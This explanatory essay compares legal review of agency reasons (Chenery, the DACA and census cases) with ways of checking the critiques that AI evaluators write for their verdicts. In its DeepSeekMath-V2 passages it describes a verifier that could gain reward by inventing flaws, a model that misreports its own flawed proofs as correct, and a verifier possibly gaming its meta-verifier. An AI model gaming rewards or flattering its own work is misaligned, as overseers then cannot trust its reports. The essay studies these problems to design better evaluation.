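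### When reasons help readers catch errors

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze.

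A simulated AI suggested maze exits to people and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. People who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often in the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small and medium ones. Tracing a route through a maze that large is much faster than solving the maze alone.

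The other studies changed the effort and the reward separately. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") gave the same route as the highlighting, but people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. Higher pay for correct answers also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

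This fits most of the evidence from human readers. Readers can quickly compare a quotation from a web page with the sentence under review, and CriticGPT's comments point to particular lines of code. Readers of an LSAT explanation can compare each step with a short passage. But a written account of a visual pattern may take as much work to check as solving the puzzle. Readers can also check a claim about a slogan's length more easily than praise for its tone.

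The mazes are a favourable case because every wrong explanation contained a visible error. But an evaluator's critique can support a wrong verdict using only true claims. The housing applicants could have confirmed in a few minutes that their assets were above the limit without learning that owning a home also disqualified them.

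## Reviewing a decision on the reasons it gives

A reader who finds a false statement in a critique still has to decide what to do about the verdict. American courts treat a decision based on bad reasons differently depending on who made it. They send a government agency's decision back even if someone can now think of good reasons for it, but an appeals court lets a lower court's decision stand if the result is correct.

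### Holding an agency to its own grounds

The rule for agencies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganize it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it ordered them to surrender the shares at cost plus 4 percent interest. It said that court decisions on the duties of trustees required this.

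The justices read those decisions differently. Courts had never barred managers from buying their own company's shares merely because they were managers. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, based on its experience of how managers can exploit their control over a reorganization. The Court accepted that this argument might have justified the order. But the Commission had not relied on it, so the Court sent the case back.

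Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the Commission could now simply reword its decision. In 1945, the Commission reached the same result, this time citing its experience and the purposes of the statute, and in 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new decision. Justice Robert Jackson complained that this made review a "hopeless formality". He also asked what experience the Commission could have drawn on, since the majority admitted that the Commission had never faced the problem.

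The rule also excludes reasons that an agency's head adds later. In 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke ended DACA, a programme that had let about 700,000 people who came to the United States as children stay and work there. Her reason was that the programme was illegal. A district court found this explanation inadequate and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum with two further reasons, that the programme was at least legally doubtful and that it was bad policy.

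In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the majority refused to consider the new reasons. An agency can explain its original reasons more fully, or it can make a new decision for new reasons. Nielsen had chosen to explain the original reasons, so she could not add new ones. The government argued that requiring a new decision would be a useless formality. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the rule lets the people affected respond in time, and spares them and the courts from dealing with reasons that keep changing. It also gives the public some confidence that the reasons are not just a convenient position for a lawsuit. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule should restrain only an agency's lawyers, but the majority held that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker" and applied the rule to agency officials too.

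Duke's original reason did not support her whole decision. The legal objection concerned work permits and other benefits, but the programme also protected people from deportation, and she had not considered keeping that part. A critique has the same fault if it points out an error in one paragraph and rejects the whole answer without discussing the rest.

A developer who asks an LLM judge to defend a verdict it has already given will get something like Nielsen's memorandum. The model writes its reasons with the verdict already in the prompt, so they can't show what it would have decided without it. Running the comparison again with the old verdict removed is closer to a new decision.

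### A reason that the record contradicted

In these cases the courts assumed that the agency's stated reason was its real one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

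More than 12,000 pages of internal documents suggested otherwise. Ross had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentioned voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first tried to get two immigration offices to request the question. Commerce staff then contributed much of the letter in which the Justice Department finally made the request. The Justice Department later declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

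The Court held that the evidence before Ross could support adding the question. It still sent the decision back, because the stated reason seemed contrived and courts cannot review an agency's reasoning if they must accept invented reasons. The government soon dropped the question, with little time left to print the forms.

This is the legal counterpart of a test for faithful reasons, and it was just as demanding, because nobody could have found the mismatch by reading Ross's memorandum alone. The Court also kept such inquiries narrow. An agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, and courts normally need strong evidence of bad faith before they look into officials' thinking. Justice Clarence Thomas still warned in dissent that opponents of any policy could now allege a hidden motive and demand documents. Engineers can investigate an AI evaluator far more easily, since they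 can change a label and rerun the case without anyone's permission.

### When the wrong reason does not matter

In his 1943 *Chenery* opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter contrasted the rule for agencies with the one for lower courts. He thought it would be wasteful to send a case back so that a lower court could reinstate the same decision on a ground the appeals court had already identified. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds Acts of Congress on grounds that Congress did not state.

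Frankfurter explained the difference in terms of who has the authority to decide. An appeals court can decide a point of law for itself, so it can replace a bad legal reason with a good one. It cannot do that when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find. He treated the Commission's judgment about fair reorganizations like a jury's finding of fact, because Congress had given it to the Commission and not to the courts.

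Holding agencies to their stated grounds also gives them a reason to look for better arguments before they act, since they cannot count on their lawyers to find them later. But it adds to their work. Chen and Libgober describe how agencies have built ever larger records to survive review, and how scholars disagree about whether this seriously slows regulation.

The case for letting a correct result stand is strongest when everyone knows that the decision-maker will reach the same result again. The managers in *Chenery* won in 1943, but the agency reached the same result on new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. In the census case, the government dropped the citizenship question, but the printing deadline may explain that just as well as a change of mind would.

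Courts can also ignore an error that made no difference. In the census case, the lower court had found that Ross broke the law by leaving citizenship out of an early report to Congress. The Supreme Court disagreed, and added that any violation would have been harmless because he had fully informed Congress later.

### Whether review improves decisions

*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examines whether review makes decisions better, using a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, the Board selected 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions at random for review by full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote the judge a memorandum, so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and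 reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

The attorneys reviewed a random selection of drafts, so later differences between reviewed and unreviewed cases should reflect the review itself. Ho and colleagues used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court returned the case. The sample was large enough to make this result informative, because 5% of the drafts, or about 30,000, were reviewed. A simple comparison of rates across all cases would therefore have a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points.

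The Board nevertheless claimed to be 94 percent accurate, but the researchers rejected that figure, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). One of them, David Ames, a former head of the review office, called it essentially arbitrary and thought the attorneys who produced it could have spent their time reducing errors. If reviewers object to only about 6 percent of drafts, their corrections cannot change much. From internal records, Ho and colleagues concluded that the programme's two aims conflicted, since a stricter reviewer would have corrected more errors but lowered the Board's reported accuracy. Ho and Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

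Any draft might have been selected for review, so the study cannot show whether that possibility made judges more careful with every opinion. The laboratory experiment that Engel describes suggests that it could, because the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate. The reviewers were also the Board's own staff, and a court that can overturn a decision may have more influence. But the result is a reason not to assume that review works just because qualified people do it. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that the Board was still checking random drafts and had not fully assessed what caused its most common errors.

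### The two rules applied to AI evaluators

Applying the *Chenery* rule to an AI evaluator means throwing out any verdict with a false critique and running the evaluation again. Under the rule for lower courts, the verdict stands if it matches the trusted label, even if the critique is false. Training on verdicts alone follows the lower-court rule, while rewarding good reasons moves it towards *Chenery*.

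Developers can apply the rule for lower courts only where they have labels, as in benchmarks and training data. In ordinary use there are no labels, so a reviewer who ignores the critique has to judge the answers from scratch. The *Chenery* rule can be applied without labels, but only by a reviewer who can tell a sound critique from an unsound one.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of an evaluator's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict, and that the other half are unsound and lead to the right verdict only half the time. Then 75 of every 100 verdicts are right. Checking the verdicts against labels removes the 25 wrong ones but keeps the 25 that are right despite unsound critiques. A perfect reviewer of critiques would reject all 50 verdicts with unsound critiques, including the 25 that are right.

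Real reviewers make mistakes. Let p be the share of sound critiques and g the chance that an unsound one reaches the right verdict. If the reviewer passes a share t of sound critiques and a share f of unsound ones, and the evaluator tries again until a critique passes, the share of accepted verdicts that are right is

[p · t + (1 − p) · f · g] / [p · t + (1 − p) · f]

With p and g both at 0.5 and t at 0.9, this gives:

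| Unsound critiques that pass | Attempts per accepted verdict | Accepted verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 82% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 76% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 75% |

A good reviewer raises accuracy from 75 to 91 percent. But it rejects 45 of the first 100 verdicts, including 25 correct ones, which is the waste Frankfurter had in mind. Each attempt needs a critique and a review, so the process takes about 3.6 model calls per accepted verdict. A majority vote of three independent critiques would take three calls and be right 84 percent of the time. Review is worth using only if the reviewer is good. A reviewer that passes sound and unsound critiques equally often adds model calls without improving accuracy.

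These figures assume that each new attempt is independent. If an evaluator always misunderstands a question, running it again produces more unsound critiques until the reviewer accepts one. At a pass rate of 20 percent, that takes five attempts on average, and the accepted critique may just be the most convincing one. Developers can limit this by allowing only one or two more attempts and then sending the case to a person.

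Frankfurter's point about authority helps decide when a rerun is worthwhile. If an LLM judge rejects an advertisement for the wrong reason, but a program finds that the advertisement breaks the character limit, that is a good ground for rejecting it and another run would add nothing. If the judge prefers an advertisement because of a joke it does not contain, a reviewer cannot replace that reason so easily, because the developer wanted the judge's own assessment of the writing.

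An engineer can also apply the harmless-error rule by deleting the false claim from the critique and having the evaluator decide again from what remains. If the verdict stays the same over several runs, the false claim probably did not determine it. This takes less work than a full rerun, but the remaining sentences may reflect the same misunderstanding.

### Checking whether each alleged flaw exists

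Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a reviewer of this kind for mathematical proofs. Their verifier writes an analysis of a proof, listing any problems, and then scores it. Complete and rigorous proofs get 1, proofs with minor errors or omitted details get 0.5, and proofs with fatal errors get 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the first version of the reward was

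R = 1 − |s′ − s|

as long as the reply had the right format. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof 0 for a flaw that did not exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It checks whether the flaws the verifier reports exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which also runs from 0 to 1. A correct score justified by an invented flaw now earns 1 × 0 = 0. This is stricter than either legal rule because it requires both the right result and good grounds.

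The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs were as accurate as before. On this evidence, checking the reasons improved them but did not make the verdicts more accurate, whereas Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by rewarding matches with human reasons. Even the improvement in the reasons is uncertain, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward. The verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this meta-verifier rates highly. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had a related problem when it used the same review to correct decisions and to report their quality.

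A meta-verifier checks the flaws that an analysis alleges, so it helps much less with flaws that the analysis misses. To catch those, Shao and colleagues sample many analyses of each proof. When they label new proofs automatically, they run several meta-verifications on every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority must confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided that enough confirmed analyses support that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

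This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. They argue that it works because confirming an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, for both models and people.

It can also take a great deal of computation, more than most developers would use to compare two advertisements. For the hardest contest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before it revised anything. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

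### Scoring from the critique alone

Another design uses a separate scorer that sees only the critique, not the answers. The score then comes from p(s | c) instead of p(s | x, y, c), so the answer can affect it only through what the critique contains. The evidence lock, which scores summaries from notes fixed in advance, works similarly.

This enforces one part of the *Chenery* rule, because the result has to follow from the stated grounds. If a critique praises both answers equally, the scorer has no basis for choosing, and any preference the first model didn't state is lost. Developers have to remove any sentence that names the winner, or the scorer can copy that verdict without weighing the reasons.

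The scorer cannot check whether the critique is true. It would count o3-mini's praise toward the heading about 100 characters, however long the slogans were. It also cannot detect that a label prompted the praise.

The scorer also has no information about the answers beyond the critique, so its accuracy depends on how much the critique includes. One sentence may be enough for a proof with one fatal error. But a short critique of a poem leaves out most of what a reader would respond to, and Oldfather's worry about rulings that depend on many small impressions applies fully.

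| Design | Minimum model calls | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the verdict with a label | One, plus the cost of the label | Wrong verdicts | False critiques of right verdicts |
| Check each alleged flaw | Two | Invented flaws, and scores that the flaws do not justify | Flaws that the critique never mentions |
| Score from the critique alone | Two, the second with a short prompt | Verdicts that the critique does not support | False or incomplete critiques |

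A developer can combine the last two by having one model check the claims and another score using only the claims that pass. This takes at least three calls and still misses anything the critique left out.

### Reviewers with the same weaknesses

In all of these calculations, review helps less when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the evaluator. Shared mistakes move the system from the top row of the table of pass rates towards the bottom, where review barely improves accuracy.

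Repeating a check helps only if the model can sometimes recognise the flaw. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 5 percent chance of noticing a flaw in a proof, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. But if the model cannot recognise that kind of flaw at all, the proof passes every time, and the 64 clean reports make it seem more reliable than it is.

Shao and colleagues found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then trained the model with a reward that weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment's at 0.24. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if it comes with an accurate, well-argued admission of failure, and zero if it comes with a claim of success.

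After this training, a single model wrote, checked and revised the proofs in the contest tests, so any blind spot could have affected every step. Human experts graded the best proofs and accepted complete solutions to 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions. Those solutions had passed all 64 checks. On the other problems, the model had usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Shared blind spots seem to have done little damage in these tests, though 24 problems is a small sample, and the verifier's training had used proofs graded by experts.

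Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than it seems, since the evaluators in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests shared most of their confident mistakes despite their different designs. A reviewer that does not rely on a model's judgment is safer. The proof-checking program Lean rejects an invalid step however plausible it sounds, and a program that counts characters gives the same count regardless of a heading's wording. But someone has to translate the claim into a form that the program can check, and a critique that calls a slogan "engaging" cannot be translated that way.
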